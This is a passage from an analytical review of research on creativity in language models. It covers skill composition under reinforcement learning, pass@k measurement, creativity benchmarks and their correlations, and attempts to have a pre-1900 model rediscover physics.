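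The difficulty of a combination depends on its structure as well as its depth. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the order in which a model learned Countdown solutions. It mastered shallow, balanced expressions, such as $(a+b) \times (c+d)$, before deep, lopsided ones. At the same depth, it remained less reliable when most of the operations were on the right, as in $a - (b \times (c - d))$. Ranking problems only by their number of steps would therefore misjudge the difficulty of some of them.

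Researchers disagree more about where the ability to compose comes from. *Select and Improve*, a 2026 study of arithmetic problems, reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. The study found no improvement without those examples, even though the model had every separate skill. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

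Ma and Anand (2026) go further in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They taught models to write programs from a set of small building blocks and concluded that the ability to combine them comes entirely from supervised examples. A handful of examples that allowed no shortcut was enough to teach this ability, while more than ten times as many with shortcuts failed to teach it. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

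The disagreement may come partly from where the training starts. Reinforcement learning works only if the model occasionally succeeds, and Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model probably sometimes got right.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can fail when it starts on problems that are too hard for the model. On strings with four nested functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised practice with composed examples brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. The two stages together took less training than reinforcement learning alone.

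This explanation doesn't account for Ma and Anand's result, because their models could already combine skills before reinforcement learning and still didn't learn deeper combinations. So it is fairly well established that models need some exposure to combinations, and that this exposure can help them with deeper combinations. Whether reward alone can teach deeper combinations seems to depend on the task.

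### Measuring what a model can solve at all

Reward may have taught the trained models nothing new and only made them more likely to give answers they could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving the untrained model many more attempts.

Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. Running exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy figure, so researchers usually collect a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate the chance that a random group of $k$ contains at least one:

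$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups with no correct answer. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of those groups contain neither correct answer. So pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, or about 79%, while pass@1 is 25%. The model's score is the average over all problems.

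Before training, a hypothetical model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it has a 60% chance of solving each of six of them and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 60% |

The trained model solves seven times as many problems as the untrained model when each gets one attempt per problem, but the untrained model solves more when each gets 18 or more. Training with rewards has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

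Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they recorded scores on new competition problems as training went on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another trained copy of this model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The untrained model solved all 19 and four others. On a set of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its untrained version solved 19 of those 20.

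With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach a correct answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had answered correctly. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Programs are even harder to get right by luck, because they must pass every test.

They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. The distilled model they examined beat its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that the reinforcement learning in use at the time draws on abilities the base model already has, and they called for better ways to explore. They did not claim that every form of reinforcement learning has this limit.

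The loss at high numbers of attempts matters for creativity because a rare correct approach may be the interesting one. But pass@256 can't distinguish an ability that is absent from one that is very rarely used. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 2.5% chance of solving the problem within 256. If training makes that solution common, researchers might disagree about whether the model gained a new skill or already had it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce the right answer given enough attempts.

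Whether training adds a new ability or makes a rare success common matters less when ideas are slow to check. A laboratory can't pursue 10,000 theories of gravity, so if a model produces a good one once in 10,000 attempts, training it to do so often would be almost as useful as giving it an ability it lacked.

### Problems the untrained model never solved

Yuan and colleagues applied the same measure to their string problems. On single functions and pairs, which the model could already solve given enough attempts, the trained copy's advantage shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On chains of five functions, the advantage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks mixing easy and hard problems hide such gains, and that training gives a model little incentive to learn a new skill on problems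 where it can already get the reward without that skill.

Sun, Cao and colleagues found a starker case in a task adapted from the puzzle game Manufactoria, where the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. For example, a factory might have to accept only tapes that contain green, green, red, blue, blue in a specified arrangement. They invented a text language for these factories so that no model could have seen a solution in it. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

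Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on this family of problems because every answer scored zero. So the researchers first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This soon stopped helping, and hardly any program passed all the tests. They then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. Then accuracy rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family.

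The best evidence that the model gained a new ability is its score of zero in 128 attempts before training, rather than the sudden rise. But the model could already write programs and reason about sequences, so it may have learned to assemble known pieces in an unfamiliar language. Yuan and colleagues would still call that a new skill, because they define adding a skill as combining old ones to solve previously unsolvable problems.

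More of the usual training may also help. Sun, Cao and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and others in which longer reinforcement learning let a model solve a wider range of problems on tasks it had initially done poorly, including puzzles with shapes made of letters. The model was trained on a large mixture of tasks, so it is hard to tell what it learned and from which tasks.

A method that seems new could also have been in the model's pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty by pretraining their own model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers helped early on, but the gains then levelled off, much as they had for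 Yuan and colleagues.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics over three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of the model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning.

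The average result for ordinary training hides large gains and losses. On AIME 2025, ordinary training raised one model's pass@256 from 12% to 37%, but on another set of problems it lowered a different model's pass@256 from 74% to 55%. Ordinary training can therefore narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but doesn't always.

Cai and colleagues report 538 cases in which a base model failed all 256 attempts, of which 226 became solvable after their training. The total number of unsolved cases fell by 188, so the trained models must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Some changes in each direction are probably due to luck, because a hard problem can go unsolved in one set of 256 attempts but be solved in the next.

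Their starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 23% within 256 attempts. In the word-game study by Deshpande and colleagues, a model of the same name and size solved 24 of the 30 problems before training. The two groups may have used different prompts or limits on answer length. If a short limit cut off many solutions, some of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

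The teacher's solutions make this a test of distillation as well as reward, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve. Their result on reinforcement learning still describes much ordinary training on familiar benchmarks, but it is not a general limit, because the Manufactoria and symbol-rewriting models went well beyond their starting points without a teacher. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a review of this dispute, also concludes that making existing answers more likely cannot account for all the gains. However, it cites work by Qin and colleagues in which reward mainly made models better at carrying out familiar solutions, while weak planning still limited them on new problems.

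### Training one level at a time

These experiments suggest a middle position between the single-skill view and the ladder view. Creativity may have separate levels, where training at one level is not enough to master the next but brings it close enough for training with reward to work.

The string experiment shows how this could happen. After practice on single functions, the model solved chains of four about 1% of the time. Yuan and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per problem. If every chain were equally hard, those attempts would produce at least one correct answer for only 15% of the chains, and training would have nothing to reinforce on the rest. After practice on pairs, the model succeeded 15% of the time, so 16 attempts would produce a correct answer for about 93% of the chains. Practice on pairs therefore makes training on chains of four practical, even though the model still fails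 most attempts. Training on chains of four could then do the same for longer chains.

Testing only the lowest and highest levels of such a ladder could give misleading results. A model trained on single functions and tested on chains of four would seem to lack an ability that reward can't provide, while a model that had worked through every length in between might seem to have had one general skill from the start. In the invented-worlds experiment described earlier, sequential levels would favour the group that practises the lower levels before transformation, especially if the problems were too hard for direct training to get started.

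The order of training tasks matters, and difficulty alone doesn't determine the right order. Sun, Cao and colleagues tried to teach a model the same Manufactoria family by training it on easier puzzles first, instead of giving partial credit. They trained one copy on puzzles about matching patterns of colours and another on about equally hard puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers. The first copy went on to master the target family, which also involves finding patterns, but the second never got beyond a low score. On a still harder family, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

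For creative work, the main question is whether changing the rules of a field is a long combination of steps a model already knows. Aguilar and Aguirre treat it that way when they reconstruct the relativity of time from a series of formal operations. If they are right, there could be intermediate problems leading up to such a change. But if a new theory needs a part the model lacks, practice at combining will not supply it, just as practice with strings did not help the model that lacked Countdown's basic skills.

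The changed-method tests give little reason for optimism so far, but they don't settle whether training in sequence would work. The models were trained on the familiar method and then tested on problems that required another. Training in sequence would also have rewarded them for changing methods on easier problems first. As a next step, Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest gradually introducing problems that require a change of method.

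Most of the models in these experiments had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. A larger model may already have more of the skills being combined and succeed at combinations by chance more often, so failures in small models are weak evidence about what larger ones can learn. The successes are limited in a different way, because people designed the string functions, factory puzzles and equations, knew what a correct answer looked like and could usually tell which easier problems led up to it. A developer who wanted to train a model to find the next theory of physics would have to choose the easier problems without knowing what solution they should lead to.

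## Whether creative abilities rise and fall together across models

Most of the training experiments used small models because training large ones is expensive. Testing finished models costs much less, so researchers have compared dozens of them, including some of the strongest. These comparisons can't rule out a ladder, since an ability that all current models lack doesn't show up in correlations. But they can show whether creative skills at the lower levels behave like one ability. If those skills don't, that would count against the single-skill view even before considering new theories.

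### Fusing programs and banning techniques

In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built programming problems for two of Boden's three kinds of creativity. They started from 196 existing Python problems and had GPT-4.1 do most of the construction.

To create each of the 1,308 combination problems, GPT-4.1 merged working programs from different fields, such as data processing and graph algorithms, into one. The merged program was then run to check that it worked and to generate the correct outputs for a test suite. GPT-4.1 wrote the problem description last, so every problem already had a solution.

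The 551 exploration problems were built by having a generator ban a technique the solver had used each time the solver succeeded, with the bans accumulating until the solver failed. In one problem, the task is to find how many hamburgers a cook can make with the ingredients in stock and a budget for buying more. The usual solution is binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers, so the ban on binary search forces a different approach.

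A program earns a quality score of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Its creativity score is quality times novelty, averaged over all problems. The novelty of program $u$ compared with program $v$ is

$$N(u,v) = \bigl(1 - \cos(e_u, e_v)\bigr) + \left(1 - \frac{|G(u) \cap G(v)|}{|G(u) \cup G(v)|}\right)$$

where $e_u$ is a list of numbers representing what the program does and $G(u)$ is the set of four-character sequences in its text. On exploration problems, $v$ is a solution written without the bans. On combination problems, the score averages the distances from the source programs. The two kinds of novelty therefore have different scales.

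Both of the paper's showcase solutions to exploration problems are doubtful. The hamburger program starts from what Wang and colleagues describe as a safe upper bound, but the bound is too low because it assumes that every extra hamburger requires buying all its ingredients. Suppose a hamburger takes one roll and one sausage, the cook has ten rolls and no sausages, every item costs 1 and the budget is 10. The right answer is ten, but the printed program returns five. The other problem bans the temperature-conversion formula with its factor of 5/9, along with any direct equivalent, and the model wrote 1/3 + 2/9, which equals 5/9. Human reviewers judged 89.1% of a sample of the benchmark's problems valid, so some errors are unsurprising, but they make small differences between models hard to trust.

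### Size helps one kind and reasoning the other

Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models passed more tests, but their novelty fell or levelled off, so creativity scores rose mainly because more programs worked. Across model families, they concluded that scale helps combination much more than exploration. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model they tested, improved on combination but did slightly worse on exploration, and it solved fewer than 60% of the problems of either kind.

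They explain this by treating training as compression. A larger model can store more patterns and find more links between distant fields, which helps it combine ideas from those fields. But it also learns the usual solution to each problem more firmly, which makes it harder to find a different one.

That explanation may be right, but the size of the gap depends on how one measures improvement. The paper's detailed results for two models show why:

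| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Combination: problems solved | 9.2% | 36.4% |
| Combination: novelty | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Combination: creativity | 0.168 | 0.509 |
| Exploration: problems solved | 4.1% | 23.5% |
| Exploration: novelty | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Exploration: creativity | 0.015 | 0.168 |

From the weaker model to the stronger, the creativity score rises more on combination in absolute terms (0.34 versus 0.15 on exploration), but more on exploration as a ratio (more than elevenfold versus threefold on combination). If both tests depend equally on a single ability, improving it should raise the log-odds of solving a problem by the same amount on each. The log-odds rise by 1.7 on combination and 2.0 on exploration, so one ability could account for these two rows of results fairly well. However, two models from different companies don't establish much, and the stronger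 one also has higher novelty, unlike the larger Qwen models.

The effect of reasoning is harder to explain with a single creative ability. Switching on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, barely changed its combination scores but clearly improved its exploration scores. Both conditions use the same model, so differences in training data or size can't explain the result. If reasoning worked only by raising one creative ability, both scores should have gone up.

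However, reasoning might help with exploration problems only because they require a solver to check its program against a list of bans, and a reasoning mode provides careful checking. Combination problems have no such list. Adding a few bans to them would show whether reasoning helps with exploration itself or only with following bans.

### A direction that raises both scores

Wang and colleagues also found a way to raise both kinds of score without training the model. Their method, EvoRePE, changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They paired two prompts for the same problem, one plain and one improved by an evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered prompts and kept the best. For each pair, they subtracted the plain prompt's activations from the improved prompt's. They then found the direction along which these differences varied most and added a small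 step in that direction at one layer while the model wrote its answer.

They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B with a plain prompt and with prompts from two search methods, AlphaEvolve and GEPA. The creativity scores changed as follows:

| Prompt | Combination | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.168 → 0.174 | 0.0146 → 0.0148 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.175 → 0.193 | 0.0163 → 0.0169 |
| GEPA | 0.176 → 0.188 | 0.0162 → 0.0182 |

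All six scores rose, although the exploration gain with the plain prompt was smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the direction at any of several neighbouring layers also worked, so the result didn't depend on one lucky choice of layer. When the step was too large, the model solved fewer problems.

This direction does not seem to control a single creative skill. On the exploration half of the benchmark, novelty barely changed, falling from 0.473 to 0.469 with the plain prompt, while the share of problems solved rose from 4.1% to 4.4%. The direction came from the difference between ordinary and carefully improved prompts, so it may represent something like attention to detailed instructions, which would help with almost any programming task.

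A better test would extract the direction from combination problems alone, then apply it to exploration problems and routine programming. If it helped with exploration but not with routine programming, the two kinds of creativity would seem to share something that routine programming does not use. Even then, the direction could only draw on abilities the model already has, like the written guidance that Albalak and colleagues tested.

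### Stories, odd uses and mathematics

CreativeBench covers only programming. *CreativityPrism* compares 17 models on eight tasks in three domains: divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning. The tasks include listing unusual uses for a bottle, writing a short story around the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and solving a mathematics problem in a way that differs from the known solutions. It scores the answers on 17 measures of quality, novelty and variety.

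Measures from the same task mostly agreed. Quality and variety measures also tended to agree across tasks, but novelty measures often didn't. Models whose short stories moved between more distant ideas were, if anything, less likely to depart from known solutions in programming (a correlation of −0.25). The paper concludes that doing well in one domain or on one dimension rarely carries over to others.

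The paper's average scores for each domain look less fragmented at first. Calculating the correlations from those averages gives:

| Models | Writing and divergent thinking | Writing and reasoning | Divergent thinking and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Seven large models run by their developers | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Ten smaller open models | 0.14 | −0.43 | 0.07 |

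Across all 17 models, scores in the three domains are strongly correlated, as they would be if creativity were a single ability. Among the ten smaller models, the pattern disappears. OLMo2-13B, for example, scores 0.42 on creative writing and 0.28 on logical reasoning, whereas the much larger Llama 3.3-70B scores 0.27 and 0.53. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from the gap between the smaller and larger models, since the larger ones are better at nearly everything.

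These figures show that whether researchers find a common factor can depend on which models they include. They are not enough to conclude that small models have several creative abilities and large ones have just one. With only seven or ten models, none of the correlations within either group is reliably different from zero, and a different selection could change them a lot. The models were also released at different times, between late 2023 and April 2025.

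### Three ways to join two ideas

The lowest level of the proposed ladder may itself contain several skills. KOMBINE, the benchmark that Schapiro and colleagues built to measure combinational creativity, gives a model two unrelated things and asks it to connect them in one of three ways:

- *Association* links them through a chain of facts. One model got from radio to the Milky Way by way of the song "Vincent", the painter Vincent van Gogh and his *Starry Night*.
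- *Analogy* finds matching roles in the two and uses them to invent something. Barnacles live on a blue whale's skin much as dust mites live in a mattress cover, so the whale's equivalent of a vacuum cleaner is a grooming drone.
- *Blending* finds an abstract pattern that both things share and builds a new concept from it.

Schapiro and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Scores on association and analogy correlated at 0.71, analogy and blending at 0.70, and association and blending at 0.54. Models that found more original associations also tended to produce more original analogies. These results support a common skill more strongly than those from *CreativityPrism*, as expected, since the three tasks are at the same level and are scored similarly.

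General capability probably explains part of this. In a separate comparison, overall KOMBINE scores correlated at 0.61 with a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If each of the three tasks had that correlation with general capability and the tasks shared nothing else, they would correlate with each other at 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.37. The observed correlations are higher, so the tasks seem to share something else. That could be skill at combining ideas, but it could also be the rigid answer format or the use of language models to judge the answers.

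The 35 models are also less independent than they look. Two models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to invent concepts with overlapping properties as two models from different companies. If one company's models do well on all three tasks for some shared reason, such as similar training data, adding more of that company's models strengthens the correlation without adding much evidence.

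Blending was the hardest task, almost entirely because the models found a pattern that fitted both things only 43.4% of the time. When they did find one, 97.1% of the resulting concepts were coherent. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which describes bread but not photosynthesis. Claude Opus 4.6 found a pattern that fitted both, in which an activating agent makes inert material rise into an energy-rich structure.

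So a model can be good at joining ideas once it has found what they have in common, but poor at finding it. This is a weakness within combination, and ordinary improvement may remove it, since every pair had at least one model that succeeded. Developing a new theory also involves finding a description that covers two unrelated cases. Einstein worked in a similar way when he treated gravity and acceleration as the same phenomenon. Blending might therefore be a better place to look for early progress towards the top level than association, where models already do well.

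Schapiro and colleagues also gave the tasks to 75 people recruited online, who found valid answers less often than the average model did on all three:

| | Association | Analogy | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 59.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| People | 22.1% | 32.9% | 12.8% |

Analogy was easier than association for people but harder for models. If people and models differed only in their level of a single ability, the order of difficulty would be the same for both. The difference is most likely due to knowledge, since training on much of the web makes it easier for a model to build a long chain of true facts. Tasks ordered from easiest to hardest for people may therefore be in the wrong order for training a model.

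### Taking general capability out

A more direct way to look for a creative ability separate from general competence is to remove the effect of general competence with statistics. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, did this for 55 models. They compared scores on short word tests with results on seven creative benchmarks and used MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, to represent general capability. The benchmarks themselves varied widely in how closely they tracked it:

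| Benchmark | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Creative writing, three benchmarks | 0.87, 0.77 and 0.47 |
| Combining unrelated ideas (KOMBINE) | 0.61 |
| Research ideas from a keyword | 0.18 |
| Variety across repeated answers, two benchmarks | −0.32 and −0.59 |

Better models write better stories but tend to give less varied answers. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that larger models wrote less novel programs. If one part of creativity falls as competence rises, creativity as a whole can't simply be a by-product of competence.

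To remove capability, Schapiro and colleagues predicted each model's benchmark score $Y$ from its exam score, giving $\hat{Y}$, and then correlated the word-test score $X$ with the part left over:

$$r(X,\; Y - \hat{Y})$$

The Remote Associates Test asks for one word that links three others (cottage, swiss and cake give "cheese"). Scores on it had correlations of 0.44 to 0.62 with creative writing. After the adjustment, the correlations fell to between 0.08 and 0.28, too low to distinguish from zero. The test appears to measure general capability more than any specifically creative ability.

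A test of listing ten unrelated nouns, like the one in the word-game study, did better. Its scores still predicted creative writing on all three benchmarks after the adjustment, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.68. They did not predict the variety of a model's answers, even though a high score requires words that differ from each other. GPT-5.4 had the highest score and used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. A model can evidently learn one excellent list and keep repeating it instead of thinking of new words each time.

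After adjustment for capability, no word test reliably predicted the quality of research ideas. The comparison covered only about 20 models, so it could have missed correlations weaker than about 0.56. The adjustment can also remove too much, because some of what it removes may be creative skill that grew along with other abilities. When a benchmark correlates with capability at 0.87, even a test that ranked models exactly as the benchmark does would have an adjusted correlation of only $\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2}$, or 0.49.

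Comparing models over time could also show whether creativity is separate from general capability. In *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta tested 14 models in early 2025 on the ten-noun task and on inventing uses for everyday objects. They found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months, while models got much better at mathematics and programming. Scores on the noun task later rose. In the larger comparison by Schapiro and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 84.5, GPT-5 89.7 and GPT-5.4 91.7. Creative scores may just have lagged behind other abilities for a while, perhaps because developers were working on other things.

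### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Word tests and short stories are very different from scientific work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language technology researchers to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. Many people took this as a sign that models could already think of original research.

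In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 other researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas, assigned at random. Other experts then reviewed the resulting short papers. Ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas, for both novelty and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

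How novel an idea seems on paper is therefore at least partly separate from whether it leads to worthwhile research. This fits Shalyt and colleagues' argument that models lack a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. It's weaker evidence for a ladder of abilities, because most of these projects stayed within the ordinary methods of their field, where an idea can fail for many practical reasons. The model's proposals may have looked more novel because they left out difficulties that an experienced researcher would have noticed.

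The agents in the later paper *IdeaTaste* also struggled to make promising directions concrete, and in 2026 Schapiro and colleagues still counted the gap between ideas and execution among models' main weaknesses. But Si and colleagues used a model from 2024, and models have since become far better at carrying out technical work. Repeating their execution study with a current model would show whether models' ideas have improved too.

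### The same argument about people

Psychologists who think creativity is general often point to tests of divergent thinking, which are meant to measure a potential that a person can use in any field. Those who think it belongs to particular domains answer that these tests predict little about what people go on to create. The correlations collected by Schapiro and colleagues offer some support for both views. Scores on the ten-noun test correlate with scores on inventing uses for objects at between 0.32 and 0.51. Scores on inventing uses correlate with people's own reports of their creative achievements at only about 0.17 to 0.22, and the psychologist John Baer, a long-standing critic of the general view, reported correlations near zero.

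If the noun test were related to achievement only through the uses test, even the highest of these figures would imply a correlation of 0.51 × 0.22, or about 0.11. Asking people for ten unrelated nouns would then identify future inventors barely better than chance. However, Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking correlated with creativity-related measures at 0.27, more than any other individual trait it examined. That correlation is still low, so the general ability, if it exists, accounts for only a small part of what makes people creative.

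This evidence doesn't carry over to language models very well. People specialise, and someone who spends twenty years on poetry has little time left for engineering, which lowers the correlation between the two even if the same talent helps with both. Motivation, money and luck also affect what a person achieves. A language model is trained on poetry and engineering in the same run, and a company that spends more on training usually improves both. Creative scores should therefore be more strongly correlated across models than across people, whatever the structure of the underlying abilities.

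### Why a split under training counts for more

Low correlations between tests can have causes that have nothing to do with separate abilities. The simplest is chance. If $k_X$ and $k_Y$ are the shares of the variation in two tests' scores that reflect real differences between models, the correlation one observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{k_X k_Y}$$

Some of the low correlations in *CreativityPrism* would probably rise with more testing. Creativity tests are noisy, which lowers the correlations between them. If half the variation in each of two tests were noise, they would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same ability. Haase and colleagues found that the same model, given the same prompt, could produce anything from below-average answers to original ones. *CreativityPrism* took its main results from a single run, and two of its writing tasks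 had only 12 and 10 prompts.

Existing models also differ in many ways at once. A company may train its model heavily on code and hardly at all on fiction, and the model's scores will be uneven even if one creative ability contributes to both. The scores alone don't show how much came from practice and how much from that ability. Comparing a model with itself before and after training removes most of these differences, and running each version many times shows how much of the change is noise.

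Schapiro and colleagues gave the ten-noun test to five models that had only been pretrained and to versions of the same models that had also been trained to follow instructions. The extra training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. A change in a single ability that improves both the distance between words and the variety of lists would have moved both in the same direction, so the training must have affected at least two things.

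This is stronger evidence of a split than any of the correlations across models, but it has weaknesses. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so they received the test as a text to complete, and the format therefore changed along with the training. Variety may also just reflect how widely a model spreads its probability across possible words. Both measures involve listing nouns, so the split doesn't show whether practice at combining ideas would help a model explore a field or change that field's rules.

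CreativeBench could provide a better test of whether training on combination improves exploration. Wang and colleagues did not train models on it because they lacked the computing power, but it contains more than a thousand combination problems and several hundred exploration problems, all with automatic checks. Researchers could train one copy of a model on combination problems, rewarding novel programs that work, and another copy on an equal number of ordinary programming problems. Both kinds of CreativeBench problem come from the same 196 originals, so the training and test problems would have to come from different originals. If the first copy improved more than the second on exploration, creative practice would have carried over from one of Boden's kinds of creativity to another. If both improved equally, better programming would be enough to explain the gain.

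## Models trained on old texts and asked to rediscover physics

The models compared so far were all trained on texts about relativity, so none of them could discover it. A rediscovery test withholds a known discovery from a model and checks whether the model can reach it. The best-known version is the 1911 test for general relativity, which Demis Hassabis proposed in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily reports that he would consider a model that passed to be artificial general intelligence, which he expects sometime after 2030.

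Other researchers have written rules for an "Einstein Test" of this kind. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough, such as special relativity, and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but gets no other outside knowledge. The testers tell it which puzzle to work on but try not to point out facts that only hindsight shows to be crucial. It can ask for experimental results, which a second team supplies if scientists of the period could have obtained them. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it.

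A system could perhaps reach that pass mark for special relativity without changing the concept of time, the change that makes relativity a case of transformational creativity. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published the transformation equations while still believing in the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. A system that rebuilt his theory could match Einstein's predictions.

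### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has tried a much simpler version of the test. His model, Machina Mirabilis, also called GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters. He trained it in stages:

1. It learned to predict about 22 billion tokens of old text, nominally from before 1900.
2. It continued on about 290 million tokens of physics.
3. It learned from examples to answer questions.
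4. It practised on contradictions through reinforcement learning. Each problem described an observation that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and the model had to reason about why. A modern language model scored the answers.

Hla then tested the model on four physics problems. One concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a continuous wave, a bright enough beam of any colour should work. In fact dim blue light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light cannot. Einstein explained this in 1905 by treating light as packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency $\nu$. The most energy an electron can leave with is

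$$K = h\nu - W$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant and $W$ is the energy needed to escape the metal. If escape takes 2.3 units of energy, a blue packet of 2.8 units frees an electron with 0.5 to spare. A red packet of 1.8 units frees nothing, and a brighter red beam only delivers more packets that are too weak.

Machina Mirabilis once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on an article in *Nature*, describes this as close to the idea of light quanta. The answer is close to only half of that idea, because it lacks Einstein's link between energy and frequency. Without that link, separate pulses don't explain why colour matters more than brightness.

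The model might also have taken its half of the idea from its training texts. Isaac Newton thought light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory at length, usually to reject it. Reviving a rejected theory because new evidence favours it would still be good reasoning, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the evidence prompted the revival.

As a control, Hla could describe experiments that the wave theory explains well and count how often the model still proposes pulses. If it did so just as often, it would only be repeating a phrase.

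The model also came close to the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent when it was given Einstein's elevator thought experiment. The prompt helped a lot by supplying the thought experiment, which Einstein had to come up with himself. Most of what remains is working out how objects inside the elevator move, and mechanics textbooks of the 1890s already included exercises on a person's apparent weight in a moving elevator.

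These were the model's best moments, but most attempts failed, and irrelevant assumptions easily derailed its reasoning. According to 张, the model could produce plausible language about physics, but it mostly imitated the phrasing of historical texts and had little grasp of how the phenomena were related.

### What the scores imply about transfer

Hla's project also includes a small comparison between kinds of training. When he trained the model on general reasoning, its physics score peaked at 0.4. An intermediate version trained on contradictions scored 0.58, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. The card lists a later version, v11, as the best but gives no score for it.

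The two scores appear to share a scale from 0 to 1, but the card does not define the scale or describe the grading. If they do share a scale, and each score is an average over the four problems, the gap of 0.18 is 0.72 points in total, which a much better result on a single problem could fully explain.

Choosing the best moment in training also inflates a score. The card reports the result at step 385, where the evaluation peaked. Suppose a model's true score is 0.50 throughout, and measurements have random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 20 independent measurements will then average about 0.59. The figure for general reasoning is also a maximum, so selection may have inflated both numbers, though not necessarily equally. Hla, whose username is mhla, made many versions, and *GPT-1900 Drafts* lists four more trained on contradictions, along with others trained on mathematics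 and on general physics.

Taken at face value, the gap suggests that practice on general reasoning helps less with these problems than practice on contradictions does. This is mild evidence that explaining an anomaly needs its own practice, as a ladder with trainable levels would predict. The evidence is only mild because general reasoning isn't lower-level creative work. The single-skill view predicts that training that rewards novelty would transfer, and Hla did not compare the contradiction training with that.

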